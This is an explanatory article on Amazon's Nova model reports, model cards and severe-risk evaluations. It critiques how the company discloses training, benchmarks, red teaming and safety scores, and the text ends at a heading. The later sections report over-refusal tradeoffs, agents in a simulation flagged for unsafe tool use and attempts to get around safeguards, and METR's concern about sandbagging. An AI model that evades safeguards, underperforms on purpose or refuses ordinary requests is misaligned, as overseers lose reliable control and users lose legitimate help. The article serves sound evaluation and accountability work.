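# Amazon's Nova technical reports and model cards

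## What are the Nova reports, and what other documents go with them?

Amazon Nova is a family of foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Some Nova models take in text, images and video and answer in text, while others produce images, video or speech. The company's Artificial General Intelligence group, Amazon AGI, developed them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business, sells access to them through Amazon Bedrock, a paid service that lets customers' software send prompts to models on Amazon's machines and receive answers. Bedrock also offers models from other developers, including Anthropic, Cohere and Meta. Amazon says more than 50,000 customers use Nova.

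Most of what those customers know about how Amazon built and tested the models comes from Amazon's own documents. Two kinds are common in the industry. A technical report is a developer's own account of how it built a model and how well the model performs, written to make the case for the model to people who compare models. A model card sets out a model's uses, test results, limits and safety measures, and should help someone decide whether the model suits a particular job and where it may fail. Amazon combines the two, and prints "Technical Report and Model Card" on its Nova papers. Most of the space goes to performance. The Nova 2 report has fourteen pages of main text, and roughly the last three cover responsible AI, Amazon's name for its work on safety, fairness and six related concerns.

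### The series, December 2024 to December 2025

Amazon AGI published the family report in December 2024, when the first Nova models launched, and posted a copy to the preprint server arXiv in 2025. The report covers five models: Nova Pro and Nova Lite, which read text, images and video; Nova Micro, which handles only text; Nova Canvas, which generates images; and Nova Reel, which generates video. It is more than forty pages long, and readers can follow it without any other Amazon paper. Amazon also has a page with accompanying evaluation results and technical details on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

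The later papers rely on the family report for some details. Nova Sonic, a model that processes and generates speech, has its own report, which Amazon published on April 8, 2025 and updated on June 12. It has six pages of text, followed by references and appendices. It covers its speech tests in full, but its account of responsible AI depends on the family report. Amazon states that it followed the family report's principles and training methods, and then describes the additions for speech: a nearly imperceptible watermark in all generated audio, checks that a voice does not drift from its preset profile, and checks that the model produces no music or sound effects. Amazon also repeated the earlier red teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave), but explains what that involved only in the family report.

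Amazon (2025) published the Nova Premier report on April 30, 2025 as an addendum to the family report. It also has six pages of text before the references, and it covers a single model. Nova Premier was then the most capable Nova model for text, images and video, and Amazon offered it as a "teacher" for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The addendum includes evaluations under the Frontier Model Safety Framework, the policy on severe risks that Amazon adopted in February 2025, after the family report came out. It refers back to the family report for Amazon's general approach and the design of its red teaming, so a reader interested in the safety of Nova Premier needs both papers.

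The Nova 2 report accompanied the models' launch on December 2, 2025. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced that Nova 2 Lite was available that day and Nova 2 Pro was in preview. The report covers both models, as well as Nova 2 Omni, which reads text, images, video and audio and generates text and images, and Nova 2 Sonic, the successor to the earlier speech model. Image generation and speech therefore have no separate papers in the second generation. The report is 26 pages long, with 14 pages of main text, four of references and eight of appendices, which mostly contain the prompts and settings behind the benchmark scores.

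Here again Amazon describes its approach to responsible AI as similar to that of earlier launches and cites the family report for the details. In both the Premier and Nova 2 reports, Amazon adds that it continued to "edit and update the details" of how it carries out its design objectives, but it does not list the edits. The December 2024 description is the fullest in the series, but nobody outside Amazon can tell exactly how much of it still held a year later.

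### AWS AI Service Cards

For customers who use Nova through Bedrock, AWS also publishes AI Service Cards, which describe a service's intended uses, limits and responsible-AI design. AWS (2024) announced the first three Nova cards in December 2024, one for Micro, Lite and Pro together and one each for Canvas and Reel. Other cards cover products outside the main reports. *Amazon Nova Act* describes a service for building software agents that operate a web browser, and *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* describes a model that turns text, images, audio and video into numbers that software can search and compare.

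AWS's card *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* is useful to read with the Nova 2 report because it describes one of the report's models as it was at launch on December 2, 2025.

| | Amazon's Nova 2 report | AWS's Nova 2 Lite card |
|---|---|---|
| Likely reader | Someone comparing models from several developers | A business building an application on Bedrock |
| Models | Nova 2 Lite, Pro, Omni and Sonic | Nova 2 Lite on Bedrock |
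| Main headings | Lite and Pro; Omni; Sonic; responsible AI; appendices | Overview; intended uses and limitations; design; deployment advice; glossary |
| Capability scores | More than a dozen tables, most with rival models | None |
| Rates of safe answers | None | Three percentages |
| Outside testers | Nine named organisations | Unnamed third parties |
| Updates | No printed date or revision history | A stated release date and a promise of revision |

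The report and the card differ in other ways largely because they are written for different readers. In the report, Amazon describes uses in a line or two per model, such as customer service chatbots and document processing for Nova 2 Lite. In the card, AWS works through one use in detail. A shop wants uniform product descriptions for an online catalogue, so it gives the model a list of a trash bag's features and asks for a short paragraph. AWS calls the result "effective" if a skilled human evaluator finds that it does not contradict the facts in the prompt, contains nothing toxic or unsafe, leaves out no key product information, and is coherent and well organised. A model's overall effectiveness is the percentage of a customer's own inputs for which it returns an effective result. AWS gives no such percentage for Nova 2 Lite. It asks customers to measure it themselves because, it says,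 they know best which prompts represent their business. This is reasonable engineering advice, but it leaves much of the testing to the buyer.

The card is also a much better source than the report on the model's limits. AWS warns customers not to rely on Nova 2 Lite for professional guidance in medicine, law or finance. The model supports more than 200 languages, but AWS intends its guardrails for only fifteen of them. Customers can switch on extended thinking, which makes the model reason step by step before it answers. They pay for this reasoning but see only the word "REDACTED" in its place. AWS advises customers who need to see the reasoning for debugging or auditing to consider this carefully. The Nova 2 report presents extended thinking as a way to trade accuracy against cost and speed, and does not mention that the reasoning is hidden.

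The two documents treat fairness differently. The Nova 2 report has no passage on it. The closest it comes is citing BOLD, a public benchmark for bias in open-ended text, but it gives no BOLD score. In the card, AWS says it tries to steer the model away from stereotypes and from assumptions about which demographic group a person belongs to. It also reports that Nova 2 Lite responded safely to 95.8% of about 1,400 prompts that try to elicit biased answers. This result measures how the model behaves when someone asks for bias, but not whether it serves different groups of users equally well.

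On safety, too, the card gives figures that the report lacks. Amazon writes in the report that its tests "confirm consistent rejection of unsafe prompts", without a number. In the card, AWS reports safe responses to over 98% of 6,400 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, for instance about self-harm or animal abuse, and to over 95% of 8,500 toxic prompts. The toxicity figure describes the "end-to-end guardrails". Bedrock filters both the prompt before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the customer, so the figure measures the whole service, not the model alone. The datasets are Amazon's own, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or judge how hard the prompts were. Unlike the card, the report names public benchmarks and outside testers, including the security firm ActiveFence and the evaluation group METR, so readers can find out who the testers are and what the benchmarks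 contain.

The two documents also differ on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In the report, Amazon concludes that Nova 2 remains below the critical threshold in its safety framework. In the card, AWS writes that it sees no indications that Nova 2 Lite increases access to information about such threats, compared with internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts. The claim in the card is stronger, because a model could make dangerous information somewhat easier to obtain and still fall short of a threshold for severe harm. AWS gives no data in the card to support that claim.

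Even the card sometimes stops at the method. AWS measures robustness, for example, by rewording each test prompt in small ways that keep its meaning. If $c_{ij}$ is 1 when the model answers version $j$ of prompt $i$ correctly and 0 when it does not, the score over $N$ prompts is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j c_{ij}.$$

This measure is strict because a model that answers nine of ten versions of a question correctly gets no credit for that question. AWS does not give Nova 2 Lite's score.

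### Short model cards and the OECD report

AWS also uses the term "model card" for much less detailed pages in the Bedrock documentation, one for each of several Nova models. AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* opens with a one-sentence description of the model, gives its launch date and licence terms, and links to the service card for information about development and performance. The links do not always match the model. AWS's *Nova Sonic*, the page for the speech model, links to the service card for Micro, Lite and Pro. Someone who searches for "the Nova model card" may find a combined report, a service card or a page of product details, so it helps to check which of them a claim comes from.

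Amazon has also reported on Nova to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, under the G7's Hiroshima process. That process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and participating companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk. The submission is therefore more about Amazon's practices than the performance of any one model.

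### The wind-down of 2026

On July 28, 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was scaling back most of the Nova line. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*, the affected models were Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, which Amazon would still support for existing customers but no longer prioritise for development. Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Nova Act and Nova Forge, a service for building customised models, were to stay. Amazon moved staff and computing power to a new group, Frontier Model Research, under Pieter Abbeel. Rohit Prasad, who had led Amazon's AI work when the first reports appeared, had left at the end of 2025. An Amazon spokesperson denied that the company was retreating and described the changes as part of the product line's normal evolution.

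AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the retirement schedule for Bedrock, already listed end dates for several of these models. Premier and the original Sonic became "Legacy" models on March 13, 2026, with an end date of September 14. Canvas and Reel followed on March 30, with an end date of September 30. Legacy status closes a model to new customers, and after the end date requests to it fail unless the customer has a private arrangement. On this schedule, continued support for existing users of Premier, Canvas and Reel would last about two more months. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* noted that Amazon had announced no cutoff for Omni.

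By the autumn of 2026, Amazon's Nova lineup mixed models from different generations. In an overview updated on October 22, 2026, Amazon lists Nova Micro, Nova Pro, Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2.5 Sonic, the embeddings model, Forge and Act. It calls Nova Pro, which dates from December 2024, its most capable multimodal model, and does not list Nova 2 Pro. The oldest report in the series is therefore still the main technical account of two models on offer, while the Premier report describes a model past its scheduled end date. Nova 2.5 Sonic is newer than every report in the series. Frontier Model Research dropped the Nova name for Ergo, the model with downloadable weights that Amazon (2026) released on December 1.

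Bedrock's retirement rules cover access, prices and customised versions of a model, but not its documents. Amazon publishes the technical reports on its research website, separately from Bedrock, so withdrawing a model does not in itself remove its report. The family report is also on arXiv. Service cards are a less stable record because AWS revises them as a service changes. Anyone who later wants to establish what AWS told Canvas customers in 2025 may need a dated copy of the card.

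## What do the reports say about training, performance and responsible AI?

### Training

Amazon trained the Nova language models in stages that are standard in the industry. Nova Micro, Lite and Pro are all Transformers, the type of neural network behind almost every current language model. In pretraining, a model processes a huge amount of text and typically learns to predict what comes next. Lite and Pro were also pretrained on images and video. A pretrained model can continue a passage but does not reliably do what a user asks, so Amazon then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good answers. It also collected people's preferences between answers and used them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer.

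The last stage, preference optimisation, uses those preferences to train the Nova model itself. Amazon names two methods. In Proximal Policy Optimization, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the model in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct Preference Optimization needs no separate reward model. It uses pairs of answers that people have ranked and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Amazon does not say which method it used for which model.

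Canvas and Reel are latent diffusion models. They start from random noise in a compressed numerical form, remove the noise step by step using the text prompt as a guide, and then expand the result into an image or video.

In the family report, Amazon (2025) lists the sources of its training data in one sentence: licensed data, proprietary data, open source datasets, and publicly available data "where appropriate". It says it curated data from over 200 languages, with emphasis on fifteen, but names no dataset and gives no total size or proportions. AWS later intended Nova 2 Lite's guardrails for the same fifteen languages. Amazon describes the data for Canvas and Reel in an almost identical sentence, and AWS uses much the same wording in the Nova 2 Lite service card.

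The section on infrastructure is much more exact. Amazon trained the models on its own Trainium1 chips and on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Goodput, roughly the share of running time that goes into useful training, reached weekly averages of up to 97% in pretraining. When a failure interrupted a run on Trainium, the cluster returned to steady training in 6.5 minutes on average, against a target of nine. Saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume, paused training for about one second on H100 clusters and a tenth of a second on Trainium. Amazon also developed a technique that used roughly half as much memory as Nvidia's equivalent but required about 2% more recomputation. These figures are useful to engineers, and they also help advertise AWS, which rents out the same kinds of chips. But Amazon does not say how many chips it used or for how long, so readers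 cannot calculate the total computation.

Neither of the later reports, on Premier and Nova 2, has a training section. AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, a notice that covers all of the company's generative AI services, has a little more detail on data than the reports. In it, AWS acknowledges that it may train on web-crawled content, synthetic data, rights-protected material and, in some cases, personal information. AWS puts the size of its datasets at "thousands to trillions of data points", a range too wide to be informative about any one model.

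The newest account is a public summary of Nova 2 Lite's training content, the kind the European Union's AI Act requires. AWS last updated it on July 27, 2026. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, graded it C+ for transparency and noted that it doesn't list large public datasets individually.

### Performance

Amazon tells readers far more about what the models can do. In the family report it also estimates how much of a score could be due to chance. A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a model might have done slightly better or worse on a different set of equal difficulty. Where a score is a simple average of right and wrong answers, Amazon gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus

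$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}},$$

where $S$ is the score as a fraction and $N$ is the number of questions.

Take GPQA, a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry written by people who have or are pursuing PhDs. Nova Pro answered 46.9% of the 448 questions in the main set correctly, so

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.469 \times 0.531}{448}} \approx 0.046,$$

or 4.6 percentage points. The interval runs from 42.3% to 51.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48.4%, with an interval from 43.8% to 53.0%, so the two overlap almost completely and the test does not separate the models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.0%, and its interval starts at 53.4%, above the top of Nova Pro's. On this test, Claude was better.

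The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were on the test, not for differences in how the tester ran each model, which can matter as much. In Amazon's table, Nova Pro and Claude answered the GPQA questions with a prompt to reason step by step, while the setting for GPT-4o has no such prompt. The near-tie with GPT-4o may therefore overstate Nova Pro's relative performance.

Amazon also included confidence intervals in the Premier report. Premier scored 57.1% on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 68.0%. The gap is about as large as the one between Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the intervals are wider because there are fewer questions. They are ±6.9 points for Premier and ±6.5 for Claude, and they overlap slightly. Overlap is only a rough guide, so the difference may still be real.

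The Nova 2 report no longer gives confidence intervals for its scores, which makes differences between models look more conclusive than they are. Readers can still calculate some of the intervals. For example, Nova 2 Pro scored 81.4% on GPQA Diamond, with an interval of about 5.4 points either side, which includes GPT-5's 85.7%.

The tables in the Nova 2 report only partly support its headline claim that Nova 2 Pro "matches or exceeds" five rival models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "across broad benchmarks". Nova 2 Pro beats all five on two tests of instruction following and one test of customer-service work in telecoms, but it scores below all five on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

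The clearest example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model must fix. Amazon lists a score of 70.0% for Nova 2 Pro among the report's key highlights, but a later table gives both 61.5% and 70.0%. According to a footnote, Amazon obtained the higher score with inference-time scaling, which means using extra computation on each task, for instance by making several attempts and choosing among them. It also used an internal scaffold, the software around a model that lets it read files and run commands. Amazon doesn't describe the scaling method or the scaffold, so outsiders cannot reproduce the 70.0%.

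| Model | SWE-bench Verified | With extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Pro | 61.5% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | not given |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.2% | not given |

Amazon discloses that the 70.0% score used extra computation, and other developers also report scores obtained this way. But someone who reads only the highlights will compare it with other companies' ordinary scores. Even in that comparison, which favors Amazon, Nova 2 Pro beats only Gemini 2.5 Pro.

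Amazon includes results in which its models lose. When human raters compared images from Nova 2 Omni with those from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Omni's win rate was 39.2%, counting a tie as half a win. Nova 2 Sonic's masculine Portuguese voice had a win rate of 26.3% against OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. Amazon also publishes many of its prompts and settings, which makes the reported results much easier to check than the account of training.

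The scores are now out of date. In the Nova 2 report, Nova Pro scored 7.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while Nova 2 Pro, released a year later, scored 92.3%.

### The eight dimensions and the safeguards

Amazon organises its work on responsible AI around eight dimensions and turns them into detailed design objectives that it does not publish. The family report defines each dimension in one line and describes measures for it.

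| Dimension | Aim | Measures Amazon describes |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Consider effects on different groups | Alignment training |
| Explainability | Understand and evaluate outputs | Research into the models' behaviour |
| Privacy and security | Obtain, use and protect data and models properly | Access controls; removal of some personal data |
| Safety | Prevent harmful output and misuse | Alignment training; runtime filters |
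| Controllability | Monitor and steer the system | Alignment training; partnership with METR |
| Veracity and robustness | Give correct output even for unexpected or hostile input | Alignment training; adversarial testing |
| Governance | Build good practice into the AI supply chain | Expert reviews from the design stage onwards |
| Transparency | Let people make informed choices about using AI | Watermarks and metadata |

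The definitions are so loose that it is hard to say what would count as failing to meet one. In a companion post, Amazon gave a stronger definition of fairness, as results of consistent quality across different groups. That definition is testable, but none of the three reports includes such a test.

To align Nova, or train it to behave as intended, Amazon added responsible-AI examples to the fine-tuning stages described above. It wrote example conversations in several languages, some with a single exchange and some longer, and studied how different training mixtures affected helpfulness and harmfulness. A model trained on too many refusals will turn down harmless requests. During preference optimisation, Amazon used an additional reward model for responsible AI. When testers found a weakness, the company collected similar examples and added them to later rounds of training.

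Amazon uses separate models for runtime moderation, which filters prompts and answers while Nova is in use. The prompt filter checks for malicious or illegal content and for attempts to get around Nova's training. Amazon calls these filters "a first and last line of defense". They are useful because a company can update a filter against a new attack much faster than it can retrain a large model.

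Amazon puts an invisible watermark in every image from Canvas, its image model, and in every frame of video from Reel, its video model. It also attaches metadata to Canvas images under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media came from. Amazon designed the image watermark to survive rotation, resizing, flipping and colour inversion, and the video watermark to survive a common form of compression. The detector returns a confidence score rather than a yes or no, to reflect how much someone has edited the content. Amazon gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so readers can't judge from the report how well the watermark works.

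### Red teaming

Ordinary safety tests ask for prohibited content openly. Red teamers disguise the request. Amazon's own team developed more than 300 techniques for doing so and tried them singly and in combination, across languages and across text, images and other inputs. Four outside groups added tests in their own fields:

- ActiveFence wrote over 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories, including hate speech, extremism and political misinformation.
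- Deloitte, a consultancy, put 30 questions about biology relevant to weapons to the model. Its specialists judged the answers for scientific accuracy and for usefulness to someone who wanted to do harm, then probed further where an answer worried them.
- The Gomes Group, a chemistry laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, used one set of 39 hazardous chemicals and another of 362 common ones. For the common chemicals it asked 1,810 questions about standard hazard labels.
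- Nemesys Insights, which studies national-security risks, had eight experts work in two teams on two radiological and nuclear scenarios, over a six-hour planning cycle. It followed this with uplift studies, which compare what people can do with the model and without it.

Amazon also automated part of the work with a system called FLIRT, short for Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming. It runs as follows:

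1. Human testers identify seed prompts that may draw out a prohibited response.
2. For each of the eight dimensions, the system gives some of these seeds to a separate language model, with instructions to write more prompts like them.
3. Nova answers the new prompts, and the system evaluates the answers.
4. Prompts that produced a prohibited answer become examples for the next round.
5. The cycle repeats a set number of times.

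This makes it easy to repeat the tests on each new version of a model, and Amazon also uses it to find harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. A loop that learns from its own successes will probably find variations on known weaknesses more easily than new ones, which is a good reason to keep human testers as well.

The family report's red-teaming figures measure effort rather than Nova's performance, and the report gives no safety score for any model. It doesn't state how many of ActiveFence's 9,700 prompts produced harmful answers. The closest it comes to a result is a remark that the Gomes Group found consistent accuracy on hazard labels in single questions and longer conversations, but Amazon omits the accuracy itself.

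Developers can reasonably keep some findings private, because details of a successful attack could help other attackers and failures found during development may no longer exist at launch. Neither reason applies to an overall failure rate for the finished model. AWS's card for Nova 2 Lite, for example, gives three overall rates of safe answers without revealing any attacks.

In the Premier report, Amazon names three public benchmarks for safety and bias (BOLD, WildChat and StrongREJECT) and adds another outside tester, Innodata. The Gomes Group and Nemesys extended their earlier work to new scenarios. The report again gives no scores from these tests.

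The responsible-AI section of the Nova 2 report has one table of results, which shows how well the models perform content moderation, the task of classifying text written by others as safe or unsafe. The table uses F1 scores, which rise when a model catches more unsafe text and fall when it raises more false alarms. Nova 2 Lite came first on one of the three benchmarks with 85.84, and Nova 2 Pro came first on another with 84.88. Amazon rightly introduces the table as "not directly related to model safety", since a model may recognise a dangerous answer and still write one. A few lines later, however, the company presents the scores as a sign of "corresponding alignment", which they cannot establish. Not every score improved from the first generation to the second. On the benchmark that Lite won, the Pro model fell from 84.37 to 81.39. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier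 Model Safety Framework* (2026) later reported Nova 2 Lite's scores on severe risks.

### Tests by outside vendors

*Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety*, a post on Amazon's research blog, gives some of the safety scores missing from the Premier report, using results from two outside firms. Software from one of them, PRISM Eval, makes increasingly sophisticated attempts to get a model to produce harmful content and counts how many it needs. It needed 43 on average for Premier, 37.7 for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It needed 52 for Nova Pro, so Amazon's newer and more capable model was easier to break than the older one, a result Amazon does not comment on.

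The other firm was ActiveFence, whose testers flagged 12.0% of cases for Premier, 20.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.4% for GPT-4.1. Amazon concludes that Premier is the safest of the three, but does not say how many prompts the testers used. Under the family report's formula, the confidence intervals for Premier and Claude would overlap with 100 prompts but be well apart with 1,000. The post also does not report how often the models wrongly refused requests, and a model that refused everything would have a perfect score. Even so, these figures are more informative than anything on ordinary safety in the Premier report, because they show how often the model failed and how it compared with others.

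ActiveFence, since renamed Alice, uses the work to promote its services. Its *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026) is a customer case study with a testimonial from Amazon's responsible-AI manager. The firm repeats that Premier was safer than its competitors and adds that manual testing exposed weaknesses that automated tests would have missed, but it gives no figures and doesn't describe the weaknesses. An earlier version under the same title says that Amazon "engaged" ActiveFence for the evaluation, so Amazon was the client, although neither version mentions a fee. The evaluations were blind, which guards against some bias by the testers, but the firm also benefits from a satisfied client.

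Chatterbox Labs, another testing company, first evaluated Nova and then worked with Amazon during the training of Nova 2. *Anthropic & Amazon lead the way in AI safety for frontier models* (2024) announced that Claude and Nova showed the most progress in what the company called independent tests. In *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues from both companies explain that they tested each version of the models and passed only general findings to the training team. Chatterbox kept the test prompts from everyone at Amazon so that the models could not simply learn the test.

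Their findings are more candid than those in the Nova 2 report. Safety did not improve steadily as training went on. A later version resisted attacks better than an early one but slightly worse than an intermediate one, partly because Amazon was also trying to stop the models from refusing too much. Two late versions had similar average rates of successful attacks but were vulnerable to different techniques, so an average could hide a serious weakness. Combining techniques could also make attacks succeed more often. The software that judged the answers also needed updates as the models' responses changed.

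Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues add in *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds* that Chatterbox's software runs on the customer's own infrastructure, which let Amazon test unfinished models without handing them over. The paper reads like a draft, with several sentences that break off halfway. Neither account mentions who paid for the work. Red Hat, the software company that bought Chatterbox in late 2025, points out that the tests covered only adversarial prompts and refusals, one part of Amazon's safety work. The written accounts give no absolute rate of successful attacks for any released Nova 2 model, so customers can't learn from them how often the finished models fail.

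## What did Amazon promise about severe risks, and what has it published?

The safety tests described so far mostly concern everyday harms such as hate speech. Amazon has made separate promises about rarer and much more serious harms, such as help with building a weapon of mass destruction. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with other AI developers. The signatories agreed to publish policies on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which such risks become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

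### The Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon published its policy in time for Paris, after feedback from METR, the nonprofit evaluation group. It sets one critical capability threshold in each of three fields:

- CBRN weapons: the model can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
- Offensive cyber operations: the model would enable a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's grasp of the subject, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
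- Automated AI research and development (R&D): the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the creation of frontier models that pose severe risks.

To cross the thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks, a model's help must also go materially beyond what public research and existing tools offer. A model that guided a novice through most of the work on a weapon, but not reliably to the end, would stay below the CBRN threshold. The framework has no lower threshold that would trigger extra precautions earlier.

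Amazon promises to run two evaluations before deploying a model. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most the model can do in each field, and then a safeguards evaluation checks whether its safeguards are adequate. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon will not deploy it until its safeguards are adequate. Senior Amazon leaders approve the safeguards and decide whether to launch, and nobody outside the company has a vote. The framework also calls for tests during training and for tighter security once a model reaches a threshold. But unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not require Amazon to stop developing a model or using it internally.

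Amazon also promised to publish information about these evaluations "in connection with the launch" of each frontier model, for example in service cards, but it did not promise to publish scores.

Amazon committed in the framework to review it at least once a year. None of the Nova reports or evaluations refers to a version later than that of February 2025, and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework*, dated January 27, 2026, still cites that version. Amazon may have reviewed the framework without changing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Amazon among twelve companies that had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025.

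California has since turned parts of these voluntary promises into law. Its SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, according to the National Law Review. Developers must also publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Amazon has never disclosed how many operations it used to train Nova, so outsiders cannot tell whether the law covers any Nova model.

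### Nova Premier

Premier was the first Nova model to launch under the framework. In its launch report of April 30, 2025, Amazon named the benchmarks and the outside reviewers, and said that Premier was below all three thresholds. This kept the promise as Amazon had worded it, but Amazon gave no scores, so readers could not check the conclusion.

Amazon published the scores in July, more than two months after customers could use the model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, all at Amazon, 2025) compares Premier with the older Nova Pro on four tests of relevant knowledge. Two come from WMDP, which uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for knowledge useful to weapon makers. ProtocolQA asks the model to correct an error in a laboratory procedure. BioLP-Bench also concerns errors in procedures, but the model must answer in its own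 words, and another model grades the answer. The table also includes scores for Nova 2 Lite, which Amazon published in January 2026 together with a fifth test, on solving problems in virology experiments.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WMDP-Chem | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ProtocolQA | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| BioLP-Bench | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
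| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Krishna and colleagues describe Premier's gains on WMDP as "modest but reliable". The formula in Amazon's family report gives a margin of error on WMDP-Bio of about two points for each model, which is as large as the gain. On WMDP-Chem, the margin is larger than the gain. The gain on BioLP-Bench is well outside the margin. Premier therefore improved most clearly at finding mistakes in laboratory work, which is closer to practical help than recalling facts.

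Premier scored 30% on the virology test and Nova 2 Lite scored 29%, both above the 22.1% average for expert virologists with internet access. Amazon doesn't make this comparison. The scores show that the models have some of the troubleshooting knowledge that novices lack, though not that a model could take a novice all the way to a weapon. Premier's score is missing from the July paper and appeared only in the evaluation of Nova 2 Lite, about nine months after Premier's launch.

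Nemesys Insights, the national-security firm that had also taken part in the red teaming, tested Premier on biology more directly. It chose 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts scored each answer. Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. The paper reports this as a false-negative rate of 61%, which would fit a total of 72 prompts that Premier should definitely have refused, though the paper doesn't state that total. On scales of 0 to 10, the direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for risk.

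According to the paper, Nemesys concluded from this "limited exploratory analysis" that Premier routinely showed an ability that is necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the CBRN threshold for biology. In April, Amazon had written that Premier's deployment "does not pose an elevated security risk". Under both statements, Premier was below the threshold, but a customer who read only the April report would not have known that the model often answered questions experts wanted it to refuse.

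The threshold also depends on uplift. The July paper mentions uplift studies in its abstract, but it reports no comparison between people with and without Premier. The Nemesys test measured the quality of answers, not how much they would help someone who already had a search engine and a library.

To test whether Premier could help with cyber attacks, Amazon used public question sets and Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles in which a model must break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string. Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on the security questions but solved no more of the puzzles. Amazon's own security staff also tried to use Premier to write malicious software and find flaws in open-source code, and concluded that it was below the threshold.

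Amazon tested Premier on AI research using RE-Bench, a set of open-ended engineering tasks such as making a training script run faster without changing the resulting model. Amazon describes a few attempts but reports no scores. In one attempt, Premier used error messages to work out the structure of a damaged model step by step, but then submitted a repair that did not run.

Amazon also ran a 100-round simulation. In each round, one AI agent invented a scenario, and several copies of the tested model cooperated or competed on a research goal, with access to realistic software tools. Other models judged their behaviour and flagged unsafe tool use or attempts to get around safeguards. They flagged 32.2% of Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's, and found something to flag in 56% of Premier's scenarios, compared with 33% of Nova Pro's. Krishna and colleagues suggest that Premier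 produces more behaviour that a judge can flag because it is capable of more complex interactions, and they add that none of it crossed a threshold. That may be right, but the thresholds concern a model's capabilities, while the judges assessed how safely it behaved, and Premier, the newer model, did nearly twice as badly on that measure. The later evaluation of Nova 2 Lite includes no results from this simulation.

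### The inference to "safe for public release"

Krishna and colleagues conclude that Premier is "safe for public release". A model can be safe to release either because it lacks a dangerous ability or because safeguards stop people from using one it has. The framework has a separate evaluation for each case, but the paper conflates them.

The cyber tests are the clearest example. In one puzzle, Premier planned an attack, but Amazon's content filters blocked it from writing the last part. In several others it described the right approach and then stopped, which the paper attributes to safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge". If that explanation is correct, the low number of solved puzzles understates what Premier could do for someone who got around its training, which is what a maximal capability evaluation is supposed to measure. The tests with malicious software have the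 same problem, because refusals and filters ended some of those conversations too. The results are therefore weak evidence that Premier lacked these abilities, though they are still relevant to customers on Bedrock, where Amazon's filters are always in place.

Amazon sent METR logs from the simulation, and METR noticed that the filters had been active. It recommended repeating some of the tests with the safeguards off to rule out "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability. The paper does not report any tests repeated this way.

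For AI research, though, moderate flaws in the testing hardly matter, because the model is so far from being able to replace a whole research staff. METR read complete transcripts of six RE-Bench tasks and rescored the submissions by hand. Every submission either did not work or was materially worse than a reference solution. METR found no sign that refusals were hiding abilities, and thought that better prompting or modest fine-tuning would be unlikely to change its verdict.

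The same reply does not work for biology, because Premier's answers were already accurate and its 42 refusals and deflections may have hidden more knowledge. Premier may well have been below the CBRN threshold, but that conclusion rests on a small exploratory study and on the threshold's very demanding wording.

### What the reviewers could see

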